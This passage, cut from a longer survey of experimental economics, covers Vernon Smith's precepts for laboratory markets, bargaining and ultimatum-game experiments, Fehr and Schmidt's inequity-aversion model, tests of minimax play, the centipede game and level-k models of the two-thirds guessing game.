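so the distortion shrinks as the payments grow. Doubling them makes the second unit worth ten cents, which is more than the eight cents of trouble. A commission is cheaper. Five cents per trade also raises the gain to ten cents, and a small commission became usual in auction experiments. But a commission that is larger than the effort distorts demand the other way, because subjects can then gain by trading at a slight loss.

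### The precepts

By 1982 Smith had set out five conditions, which he called precepts and which Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, still teaches to graduate students. Nonsatiation is the assumption that subjects always want more of the reward. Saliency requires that the reward depend on what a subject does, in a way that he understands. Profit from a trade is salient, but a fee for turning up is not. Dominance requires rewards large enough to outweigh effort, boredom and whatever other motives the subject has in the task. (It has nothing to do with the dominant strategies of game theory.)

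The fourth precept, privacy, is that each subject knows only his own payoffs. People may care about what others earn, out of kindness, envy or a wish to come first, but they cannot act on this if they don't know what others earn. Siegel and Fouraker had found in 1960 that bargainers moved towards equal profits as they learned more about each other's payoffs. Privacy helps in tests of market theory by keeping these motives out, but it is less helpful in tests of game theory, which usually assumes that players know each other's payoffs. Hiding the payoffs therefore changes the game being tested, while revealing them lets subjects act on the other motives again.

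Parallelism, the last precept, is the assumption that what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it under similar conditions. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, compares it with astronomers' assumption that the laws of motion tested on earth also apply to the stars. He replies to critics who call experiments unrealistic that if the theory also leaves out the missing feature, their complaint applies equally to the theory, and that if they have no field evidence that the feature matters, they are only speculating. He adds that an unrealistic experiment can help to explain the real world. For example, Fouraker and Siegel found that even two or three sellers of an identical product tend to compete until their profits disappear, which may be why companies work so hard to make their products different.

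Smith's first answer works well for tests of a theory. His second seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because someone who applies a laboratory result to the stock exchange is making a claim about the stock exchange and should have some evidence from it. Healy, following Roth, takes the more modest view that experiments provide examples worth considering in the field. Later auction designers could compare the laboratory and the field directly.

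Smith also used induced values to test a theory of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had shown that if demand grows steadily and prices respond to shortages, the price will lag below the level that would clear the market. This is hard to check with field data, because the market-clearing price is unknown. Smith knew it because he had created the demand. In two markets, with 27 Stanford students and 47 schoolteachers, he raised the buyers' limits nearly every period without telling anyone. At first the trades fit Arrow's theory, with only four of the first 30 above the market-clearing price. But by the fifth period of the first market, all but one of the trades were above it, and the same happened in the second market a period later. The traders had come to expect rising prices and were acting on that expectation.

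### Honesty, plain words and lottery tickets

Payments only motivate subjects who believe they will get them. Psychologists often deceived their subjects. According to Gneezy's *Experimental methods*, a critical review published in 2026, Siegel worried that students were so used to hoaxes that they might not believe an experimenter who promised to pay them. Smith and Charles Plott, another pioneer of market experiments, made it a rule not to deceive subjects, and the journal *Experimental Economics* still refuses papers that break it. Smith later wrote that his real reason was that deception is immoral. The practical argument is that an experimenter who lies makes subjects suspicious of everyone else's instructions. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this by deceiving some subjects, telling them so afterwards and inviting them back. Deceived subjects were less likely to return, and many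 who returned behaved differently in later games. But a review by Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence that one researcher's deception damages another's reputation.

The rule has never covered everything that subjects might call deception. Economists let an experimenter withhold the purpose of a study, but not say anything false. They also accept field studies of discrimination in which assistants pretend to shop for a car, although the salesman is deceived and may lose a real sale as a result.

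Smith also recommended neutral wording. If the experimenter calls the imaginary good "wheat", subjects' opinions about wheat may affect how much they value it, when its value should come only from the payment schedule. Gneezy cites an experiment by Liberman and colleagues in which subjects cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game. This is Schelling's point about labels again. The name may change what people want, or only what they expect others to do. In an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, it changed their expectations.

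However, neutral wording can confuse subjects. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. When Enke and colleagues used plain cards and colours, about 20% of subjects got it right. When the rule was about the legal drinking age in a bar, about 60% did. Offering several months' salary for the right answer made no significant difference to either figure. Higher rewards therefore don't help someone who has misunderstood the question, and subjects who make the same mistake at high stakes may still have misunderstood the task rather than understood it and chosen badly.

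Experimenters studying games also gave subjects a new opponent each round, as Nash had proposed to Flood. Subjects could then learn the rules over many rounds without building up trust or a grudge. Trust and grudges were less of a worry in Smith's markets, where one trader among twenty or thirty could do little to reward or punish another.

Payments in money leave one problem unsolved. The derivation of induced value worked because the buyer knew exactly what he would earn. When chance is involved, as in an auction where he may or may not win, the shape of his utility function matters again. The lottery tickets in Roth and Malouf's bargaining experiment avoided this, because someone with a share *t* of the tickets has an expected utility of

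*t* × *U*(prize) + (1 − *t*) × *U*(nothing)

This is a straight line in *t*, whatever the shape of *U*. A cautious person might prefer $4 for certain to an even chance of $10. But if he is offered either 40% of the tickets for certain or an even chance of getting all of them or none, he is choosing between a 40% and a 50% chance of the same prize. He should take the gamble, however cautious he is about money.

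But lottery tickets control for attitudes to risk only in people who treat probabilities as expected utility theory says they should, and the French economist Maurice Allais had found in 1953 that people often do not. He asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many preferred the certain sum. He then offered an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, and many of the same people preferred the second. In expected utility theory the two pairs are the same choice, because taking an 89% chance of 100 million out of both options in the first pair gives the second pair. Someone who takes the certain sum should therefore also take the 11% chance. Allais's questions were hypothetical, but Roth notes that later experimenters got the same pattern with smaller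 amounts of real money.

### Mistakes that cost pennies

Even subjects who believe the experimenter and understand the task may have little reason to get it exactly right. In 1989 the economist Glenn Harrison made this objection to experiments on auctions in which the winner pays his own bid. Subjects regularly failed to bid what equilibrium theory predicted, but Harrison argued that their mistakes had cost them almost nothing.

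Suppose four bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and none of them minds risk. In equilibrium each bids three quarters of his value. A bidder with a value of $6 should therefore bid $4.50, which wins if all three rivals bid less. This happens with probability (4.50/7.50)³, or 21.6%. If he bids *b* instead, his average profit is

(6 − *b*) × (*b*/7.50)³

| Bid | Chance of winning | Average profit |
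|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 15.2% | 30.3 cents |
| $4.50 | 21.6% | 32.4 cents |
| $4.80 | 26.2% | 31.5 cents |
| $5.00 | 29.6% | 29.6 cents |

Bidding 30 cents too much costs a subject less than a penny per auction on average, and bidding 50 cents too much costs him about three cents. Such bids clearly violate the theory, but the subject still earns more than 90% of what he could have, and he might reasonably not have bothered to look for a more profitable bid.

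One reply is that indifferent bidders should err in both directions. In the example, bidding 50 cents too low costs even less than bidding 50 cents too high, so careless bidders should underbid at least as often as they overbid. Subjects in these auctions mostly overbid, which small penalties cannot explain. Something else has to push the bids up, perhaps dislike of risk or pleasure in winning, although it would not have to be strong when mistakes cost so little.

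A more constructive reply is to make mistakes cost more. Paying ten times as much is an expensive way to do this, since the overbid of 50 cents on the original scale would then cost the bidder 28 cents, still only 9% of his earnings. Siegel and Fouraker found a better way in 1960 when they redrew the payoff tables so that the best agreement paid clearly more than the agreements close to it. Experimenters can't always do this when the theory fixes the shape of the payoffs, as it does in an auction, but they can report the cost of each deviation as well as its size. Theorists later built the cost of mistakes into their predictions.

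### Traders with no intelligence

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether Smith's markets had come close to the predicted outcome because the traders pursued their own interests sensibly. They replaced the people with computer programs that chose bids and offers at random, had no memory and did not try to make a profit. Their only restriction was a budget rule under which no buyer could bid more than his unit was worth to him and no seller could ask for less than his cost. The random traders captured nearly all the available gains, about as much as human traders did. Without the budget rule they did worse.

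The rules of the double auction explain most of this result. A buyer with a high value can make high bids, so even if he bids at random, he is more likely than other buyers to make a bid that a seller accepts. Low-cost sellers have the same advantage. The people who ought to trade therefore tend to trade first, and those left over usually can't find a partner within their budgets.

Random traders' prices, however, start out as erratically each day as they did the day before, because the traders learn nothing from one day to the next. Smith's subjects made the predicted number of trades on the first day but took several days to reach the predicted price. This fits the same explanation, since the rules of the auction can produce the trades, but prices become steady only if traders remember earlier days. The theory correctly predicted the gains from trade, but this was no evidence that the traders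 were rational, because random traders also fulfilled the prediction. An experiment can show something about the players only if it tests a prediction that random players would fail.

### Have the rules been worth it?

If these rules make experiments more reliable, other researchers should replicate their results more often. Gneezy compares a replication rate of 61% in experimental economics (Camerer and colleagues, 2016) with 36% in psychology (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), and thinks that economists' stricter procedures probably explain the difference. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The economics figure represents 11 successes in 18 attempts, and if four of those successes had been failures, the rate would have been 39%. The two projects also repeated different kinds of studies, so the comparison can't separate the effects of paying subjects, not deceiving them, and the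 choice of topic.

Gneezy nevertheless wants economists to apply the rules less rigidly. Many experiments now take place online, where the same people also take part in psychologists' studies and have no reason to think that economists are more honest. He suggests that economists keep the ban on deception in physical laboratories and forbid only outright lies online. But online subjects who doubt what they are told may also doubt that they will be paid as promised, and there is no induced value unless they believe this. Their doubt seems a better argument for another idea he mentions, an online platform with strict rules that all its participants know.

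Gneezy is more persuasive about money. Smith had argued that people's own interest in a task is usually weak and short-lived, so payment should easily outweigh it. Gneezy cites later experiments in which small payments made people try less hard, perhaps because people took them as a sign that the task was unimportant, and others in which very large payments made people perform worse under pressure. Raising payments therefore does not always bring an experiment closer to dominance. Gneezy also objects more broadly that payments add to the motives people already have and may interact with those motives in ways the theory of induced value does not account for. This may not matter much in an anonymous market with private payoffs, but it matters a great deal when two people have to divide ten dollars and each can see what the other will get.

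## 1982 to 1999: Bargaining experiments and the end of pure self-interest

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have ten dollars to divide. One of them, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. They get the suggested amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise.

Backward induction starts with the responder. If both players care only about their own money and the smallest coin is a cent, the responder accepts any positive offer, because one cent is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers one cent and keeps $9.99. In a second subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts, since he gets nothing either way. There are also Nash equilibria in which the responder plans to refuse anything under $4 and the proposer therefore offers $4. Backward induction rules these out, because a selfish responder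 who was actually offered $3 would take it.

A responder's refusal in the ultimatum game is unusually hard to reconcile with self-interest, because he doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. He sees the offer and chooses between that amount and nothing. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a self-interested hunter may settle for hare because he doubts that the other will hunt stag.

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had German students play the game for sums between 4 and 10 marks. Falk summarises the results in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The 21 proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered exactly half. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, but responders refused five of the 21 offers.

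Harrison later defended auction theory by arguing that subjects' mistakes cost them almost nothing. That defence does not work well for these bargaining experiments, because a responder who refuses three marks loses three marks. Samuelson notes that this is true whatever the responder believes about how others play.

### The theory restored, then not

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton replied in 1985. They conceded that the German results seemed to "preclude a predictive role for game theory" in bargaining, but thought the ultimatum game was an unfair test because it gives one side all the power. They let subjects bargain over 100 pence for up to two rounds. If the second player refused the first offer, he could make his own, but only 25 pence remained.

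The second round is an ultimatum game with the roles reversed, so a selfish second player can expect to get nearly all of the 25 pence. He should accept a first-round offer only if it is higher than that, so the first player should offer about 25 pence. On the first play, the most common offer was an even split. But when people who had been second players became first players, their most common offer was close to 25 pence. Binmore and his colleagues concluded that people may start out fair but play strategically once they have been the second player.

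However, the instructions told subjects that maximising their winnings would do the experimenters a favour. Such an instruction may show people what the experimenter hopes to see, even though Smith's fourth market suggested that it does not give them a motive. The experiment also tested only one predicted value, a quarter of the money, and subjects could have arrived at that amount for some other reason.

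Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth dealt with the second problem in 1989 by running eight versions of the game. Pairs divided $30 over two or three rounds, and each round of delay cut a player's money to either 60% or 40% of its value, with different rates for the two players in some versions. In the two-round versions, the second player can take everything in round two, so the opening offer should depend only on his rate and not on the first player's. He should get 60% of the $30 if his money keeps 60% of its value, and 40% if it keeps 40%.

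Behaviour did not follow these predictions. Offers tended to lie closer to an even split than the theory allowed, and the first player's rate mattered where it should not have. Samuelson finds this more disconcerting than a missed number, because the role of impatience was one of the main insights of the theory. (Bargaining theory had more success with outside options, where subjects responded in the predicted direction to the difference between choosing to leave and being forced to.)

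Ochs and Roth also found that about four in five players who refused an opening offer then proposed a split that gave them less money than they had just refused. A player might turn down $9, for example, and then ask for $6 of what remained. Nobody who cares only about money does this. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern in earlier experiments, including the one by Binmore and his colleagues that had seemed to restore the theory. Many of the players in that experiment had therefore also given up money to avoid an unequal split.

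### Three months' income

Critics could still make the usual objection that the stakes were too low. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) compile three comparisons of the game played for small and large sums. In Indonesia, the largest sum equalled three months' income for the subjects.

| Country | Sum to divide | Number of offers | Offers of 40% to 50% | Offers below 20% |
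|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 66% | 0% |
| Indonesia | 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 57% | 5% |
| United States | $10 | 24 | 83% | 0% |
| United States | $100 | 27 | 74% | 4% |
| Slovakia | 60 crowns | 240 | 75% | 0.4%* |
| Slovakia | 1,500 crowns | 250 | 69% | 8%* |

*Below 25%.

Higher stakes moved offers slightly towards the prediction in all three countries. In Indonesia the number of near-equal offers fell from about 23 of 35 to 21 of 37, which could easily be chance. The Slovak samples are larger, though they count each person's offers over ten rounds. Even when the sum was 25 times as large, more than two thirds of Slovak offers were near an even split. Slovak responders refused a given percentage less often when the sum was large, as one would expect if people enjoy turning down a bad offer but must give up more money to do so.

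### Nine bidders in four cities

In 1991 Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir published experiments they had run in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In each city some subjects played the ultimatum game and others played a market game. In the market game, nine proposers each offered a share of a sum to a single responder, who could accept or refuse the highest offer. If the responder accepted, the proposer who made that offer kept the rest and the other eight got nothing. A random draw settled ties.

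If the highest offer is 80%, a rival who offers 81% can win and keep 19%. The same argument applies to every offer below the whole sum, so in equilibrium at least two proposers offer everything and the responder takes it all. The markets in all four cities reached this outcome, which is about as unequal as possible, within five or six rounds.

Offers in the ultimatum game stayed far above the near-zero amount that pure self-interest predicts. In the last round, 70% of offers were between 40% and 50%, and only 3% were below 20%. Proposers in Jerusalem and Tokyo offered less than those in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo refused less often. If the proposers in those two cities had simply been greedier, responders should have refused more often. It seems more likely that people within each city roughly agreed on what was acceptable, and that this standard varied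 between cities.

The two games together limited theorists more than either did alone. The market game, in which one person got everything, counted against three explanations of the bargaining results. If people insisted on equal shares, they should not have produced such an unequal outcome. If students couldn't work out an equilibrium, or if ten dollars was too little to think about, they should not have found the market equilibrium in six rounds for similar stakes. The market results alone would have fit the view that people care only about their own money, but the ultimatum game contradicts it. Saying that people are fair in bargaining and selfish in markets just repeats the findings. A useful theory had to predict both results from one description of what people want.

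That description also had to account for cultural differences, which were much larger than experiments with students in four cities had shown. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers and reported the first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused an offer, however low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders sometimes refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation beyond the family.

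### A formula for falling behind and getting ahead

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. For two players with earnings *x* (one's own) and *y* (the other's), utility is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The weight *a* applies when the player is behind and *b* when he is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than *a*. A selfish person has *a* = *b* = 0. Someone with *b* = 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player, because giving it away closes the gap by two dollars.

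Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share *s* below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Refusing gives both players nothing and a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts only if

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, or *s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 1, he refuses any offer below a third of the total. An offer of $3 out of $10, for example, is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to him. The threshold rises to 4/9 when *a* = 4 and stays below one half however large *a* gets.

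The formula also explains the strange counteroffers. If a player with *a* = 1 is offered $9 out of $30, accepting leaves him $12 behind the other player and gives him a utility of 9 − 12 = −3. If he rejects the offer and delay shrinks the $30 to $12, an even split gives him $6 and a utility of 6, so he prefers it even though he gets $3 less.

The proposer may still be entirely selfish. From the results of many ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt estimated that 30% of people accept anything (*a* = 0), 30% want at least a quarter (*a* = 0.5), 30% want at least a third (*a* = 1) and 10% want at least 4/9 (*a* = 4). A selfish proposer who knows this but not which kind of responder he faces can expect to earn:

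| Offer out of $10 | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 30% | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $3.33 | 90% | $6.00 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 |
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

A proposer who expects smaller offers to be rejected does best to offer a third. Much of proposers' apparent generosity could therefore be backward induction by people who know that responders are not selfish.

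However, refusals alone do not establish that responders dislike inequality. A spiteful responder who subtracts half the proposer's share from his own, whoever is ahead, has a utility of *s* − (1 − *s*)/2 and also refuses anything below a third. No number of refusals would distinguish him from someone with *a* = 1, just as Smith's auction bids could not separate two kinds of bidder. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner fitted a different utility function to the four-city data and found that responders in every country placed a negative value on the proposer's earnings.

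### Why the same people bid away everything

In the market game there are ten players, and Fehr and Schmidt have each of them compare himself with the other nine, so every gap counts for a ninth. Suppose the highest offer is *s*, above one half. A proposer who loses gets nothing and is behind the responder by *s* and behind the winner by 1 − *s*. His utility is

−(*a*/9) × (*s* + 1 − *s*) = −*a*/9

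The winner earns 1 − *s*, is behind the responder by 2*s* − 1 and is ahead of eight losers by 1 − *s*. His utility is

(1 − *s*) − (*a*/9)(2*s* − 1) − (8*b*/9)(1 − *s*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of winning:

(1 − *s*) × (1 + 2*a*/9 − 8*b*/9)

Since *b* is below 1, this is positive for every offer short of the whole sum, so each proposer wants to outbid the others slightly until the offer reaches the whole sum. A stronger dislike of being behind, meaning a larger *a*, increases the advantage of winning and makes a proposer keener to win. Fehr and Schmidt prove that competition drives the offer to the whole sum whatever the players' weights are.

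The games differ in who can prevent inequality. A responder in the ultimatum game can make both players equal by refusing the offer, which leaves them both with nothing. A single bidder in the market can't prevent inequality, because someone else will win if he holds back, so he may as well try to win. This also explains an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer made an offer to five competing responders. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. If one responder will accept anything, the others can't prevent inequality by refusing. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, 30% of people would accept anything, so 83% of groups of five contain at least one such person (1 − 0.7⁵).

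But the market results provide little direct evidence for the formula. They fit any values of *a* and *b*, including zero, so selfish bidders would have behaved the same way. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a more revealing market in which the winning proposer can still withdraw and leave everyone with nothing. A selfish winner would never withdraw, nor would one who is glad when others do well. A winner who hates earning less than others might, so the responder could prefer an even split to a higher offer that the winner may withdraw.

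### Were the weights chosen to fit?

Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion has two adjustable weights per person, so it can fit many different results. In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006), Shaked objected that it can predict anything from competitive to cooperative outcomes, depending on the weights chosen. Fehr and Schmidt had addressed this problem in 1999 by taking the weights from ultimatum games and using the same ones for other games, a test they called "rather crude".

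In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, groups of four could contribute to a common fund that paid each member 40 cents for every dollar put in. Contributing a dollar costs the giver 60 cents, so a selfish person gives nothing, even though the group would gain. In a dozen sets of similar experiments with 1,042 subjects, 73% gave nothing in the last round. Fehr and Gächter then let members pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who had contributed. If all players were selfish, none would pay for this and the option would change nothing, but about 80% of subjects now contributed everything.

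Fehr and Schmidt attribute this to people who dislike inequality enough to punish those who hold back. These enforcers must also be willing to contribute when everyone else does. Someone who alone keeps back a dollar gains 60 cents but ends up a dollar ahead of the others, and being ahead lowers his utility by *b*. He will therefore contribute only if *b* is at least 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt had assigned exactly 0.6 to the 40% of people who offer an even split in the ultimatum game, and they calculated that 61% of groups would contain the enforcers needed for full cooperation.

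But an even split shows only that *b* is above 0.5. A value of 0.55 would fit the ultimatum offers equally well, and then no group would meet the condition. The calculation also assumes that the people with the highest *a* always have the highest *b*, which Fehr and Schmidt admit is not fully realistic. The 61% therefore shows that one set of weights can fit both games, which is weaker than a successful prediction.

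Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics: Where next?*, used this research as a case study to argue that experimenters should tighten their standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, had already replied that the criticism was "not substantiated". Eckel and Gintis, in *Blaming the messenger*, defended the theory with a wider body of experiments. Binmore and Shaked pointed out in their rejoinder that neither reply had disputed their factual claims.

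Some results contradict the theory, so the critics go too far when they say it can explain anything, though they seem right about calculations like the 61%. Since *b* is below 1, nobody should refuse more than half, but some Au and Gnau responders did. The threshold *a*/(1 + 2*a*) is a percentage, so a larger sum should not make responders more willing to accept a small share, but it did in Slovakia. Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders accepted much smaller shares when they knew that a random device had chosen the split, although the inequality was the same. People apparently care about the proposer's intentions. Fehr and Schmidt knew that intentions mattered, but left them out because the existing theory of intentions covered only two-player games and was hard to apply.

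The formula also predicts groups better than individuals. In 2011 Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann had the same subjects play four different games. They measured each person's *a* from the offers they would refuse and their *b* from what they would give up to make an unequal split equal, then used both to predict that person's choices in the other games. The predictions worked fairly well for the group but much less well for each person. They also found no correlation between *a* and *b*, although the 61% figure had required a perfect correlation.

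### The motive or the reasoning

These failures concern the formula for people's motives. James Andreoni and John Miller tested a separate question, whether people pursue their motives consistently, using the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say. Riedl (2011), in *Experimental Economics*, describes how they varied the price of giving. In one version, each unit the dictator kept was worth $1 to him and each unit he gave away was worth $4 to the other person. If a consistent dictator chooses one division over another, he should not later choose the second when the first is still available.

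Nearly all the subjects were consistent in this sense, but only about a quarter were strictly selfish. So whatever most of them wanted, they pursued it in the orderly way that economic theory assumes. (The dictator game is awkward for Fehr and Schmidt's formula too. It implies that a person gives half if *b* is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, whereas many real dictators give something in between.)

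The ultimatum game results mainly contradicted the assumption of selfishness. If responders care about more than money, refusing a low offer is a best reply, and a proposer who offers a third has reasoned backward correctly. Smith's precept of privacy had kept such concerns out of the market experiments.

In longer bargaining games, however, most of the untrained subjects whom Johnson and his colleagues studied did not look at the last round first, and no utility function can account for that.

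## 1987 to 2025: Models of error and limited reasoning

Bargaining experiments are an awkward way to study reasoning because people's choices also depend on their motives. To study reasoning by itself, experimenters turned to games in which fairness could hardly matter. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, also made a more basic complaint, that theorists had done a remarkable amount of work while largely ignoring whether game theory is meant to describe actual choices.

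### Right on average

Fairness matters least in zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in a two-player zero-sum game has a "minimax" strategy, which guarantees a minimum average payoff however well the other plays. A pair of minimax strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. These strategies often require random moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can beat a predictable player.

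O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, designed a game that subjects could easily understand. Each player secretly picks an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both pick jokers, or if they pick two different cards that are not jokers. Otherwise the second player wins.

Suppose the second player picks the joker with probability *j* and each other card with probability *n*. The first player then wins with probability *j* if he picks the joker and 2*n* if he picks any other card. If these two numbers differed, he would use only the better choice, and the second player could take advantage of that. So in equilibrium *j* = 2*n*. Since *j* + 3*n* = 1, the second player picks the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time. The first player uses the same probabilities and wins 40% of the time.

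A round can only end in a win or a loss, so attitudes to risk don't matter, as with Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets. Spite doesn't matter much either, since a spiteful player and a greedy one both want to win.

Averaged over all subjects, card frequencies and the proportion of wins were almost exactly as predicted. But O'Neill noticed that individual subjects differed more than predicted. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, then looked at the order in which each player had played his cards. They found strong evidence that a player's choices depended on his own earlier choices, and several players also reacted to their opponents' past moves. Players did not get closer to minimax with experience.

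A player who repeats the sequence joker, ace, joker, two, three uses each card exactly as often as minimax play requires. If he is the first player, an opponent who spots the pattern can beat him every time by playing the joker against his other cards and any other card against his joker. Researchers can't distinguish him from a perfect player from averages alone. Brown and Rosenthal suggested that the players had not expected minimax play from their opponents, since studying past moves is pointless against someone who chooses at random.

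Professional athletes play closer to equilibrium than laboratory subjects do, at least in their own sport. A penalty kick in football is close to a zero-sum game in which the kicker and the goalkeeper each pick a side. In equilibrium, a kicker scores equally often on both sides, because otherwise he would gain by using the better side more. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players' success rates were equal across their options and that their choices did not depend on their previous ones. *Nash at Wimbledon*, a study of half a million tennis serves, also found that professionals played closer to the theory than laboratory subjects. Women's serves fit the theory less closely than men's, but far more closely than the choices of O'Neill's subjects.

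It is less clear whether this skill carries over to other games. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional footballers play O'Neill's card game in the laboratory, and reported that the professionals, unlike students, played much as the theory predicts. John Wooders reanalysed the data two years later and disagreed. He found that professionals who used a card too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too rarely in the second, as people do when they try to get their averages right.

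### Passing up a growing pile

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a pile of money or pass. If a player takes, the game ends. If he passes, the pile doubles and the other player decides. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used these payoffs in their basic version:

| If the game ends with | First player gets | Second player gets |
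|---|---|---|
| First player taking at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player taking at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player taking at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player taking at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody taking | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4 the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he should take. The first player can foresee this and should take at move 3, where he gets $1.60 instead of $0.80. The same reasoning applies at moves 2 and 1, so the first player should take $0.40 immediately, even though both players would get at least four times as much if nobody ever took.

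The first player took at once in only 37 of 662 games (about 6%), and in 23 games nobody took at all. These totals include a longer, six-move version, where under 1% of games ended at the first move, and a version with payoffs four times as large, where 15% did. Higher stakes therefore brought behaviour somewhat closer to the prediction, as they had in ultimatum games.

Passing is sensible if there is some chance that the other player will pass too. Suppose the first player thinks at move 1 that his opponent will pass with probability *q*. By taking he gets 40 cents. By passing he gets 20 cents if the opponent takes and can have $1.60 if the opponent passes, so he should pass if

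1.60*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.40

which holds whenever *q* is above 1/7. The threshold is also 1/7 at moves 2 and 3, because all the payoffs double each time. In the basic version, about a quarter of the second players who reached the last move passed and gave up half their money. That was enough to make passing worthwhile at move 3, where it earned the first player more than $2 on average instead of $1.60.

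So many people who passed may have been reasoning well about opponents who did not behave as the theory says. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that subjects believe a few of the others are altruists. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early and take later, since his opponent can't tell him from an altruist. EconPort, an online teaching resource, describes another explanation, that some people pass because they are experimenting or press the wrong key. Under either explanation, a few unusual players can change what everyone else should do.

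In a replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), subjects played ten rounds of each version against changing opponents. Play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

### Two thirds of the average

Altruism can't explain how people play the guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize.

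The average can't be above 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense, then none above 29.6, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But a real person might start by assuming that the others guess at random. Their average would then be about 50, so he should pick 33. If he expects the others to think of this, he should pick 22, and if he takes the reasoning one step further, he should pick 15.

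In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students and a prize of 20 marks, or about $13. None of the 67 students whose target was two thirds of the average chose 0 in the first round. Their average choice was 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and no more than a tenth fit three or more steps of reasoning.

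Nagel also tested where the reasoning starts. If people had begun by ruling out guesses that can't win, their choices should have clustered around 67, 44 and 30, but they didn't. She also ran the game with other multiples of the average. With one half, the steps from 50 are 25 and 12.5, and the average guess fell to 27. With four thirds, the steps are 67 and 89, and the average guess rose to 60. The choices shifted as a starting point of 50 implies, which is better evidence for that starting point than a good fit to one version of the game.

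These results led to level-k models. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had found similar patterns in 1994, in games with small payoff tables. Most people in such experiments seem to use one or two steps of reasoning.

A level-2 player has thought further than level 1, yet oddly believes that everyone else is at exactly level 1. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong corrected this in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the levels below his own. They assumed that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose only adjustable number is the average number of steps of reasoning. An average of 1.5 steps fitted many games.

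At that value, there are one and a half times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore thinks that 40% of the others pick 50 on average and 60% pick 33.3. He expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, while a level-3 player picks 23.9. The model predicts an average guess of about 33.5, compared with the 36.7 that Nagel observed.

When Nagel's groups repeated the game, their guesses fell. In one session where the target was two thirds of the average, the average guess went from 37.7 to 20.2, 10.0 and 3.2 over four rounds. When Nagel counted the students' steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common number was still two. If everyone in a group takes two steps every round, the average is multiplied by 4/9 each time, so an average of 36.7 falls to about 3 in three more rounds without anyone reasoning more deeply. Convergence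 to equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that people think as the theory says they do.

### Equilibrium with mistakes

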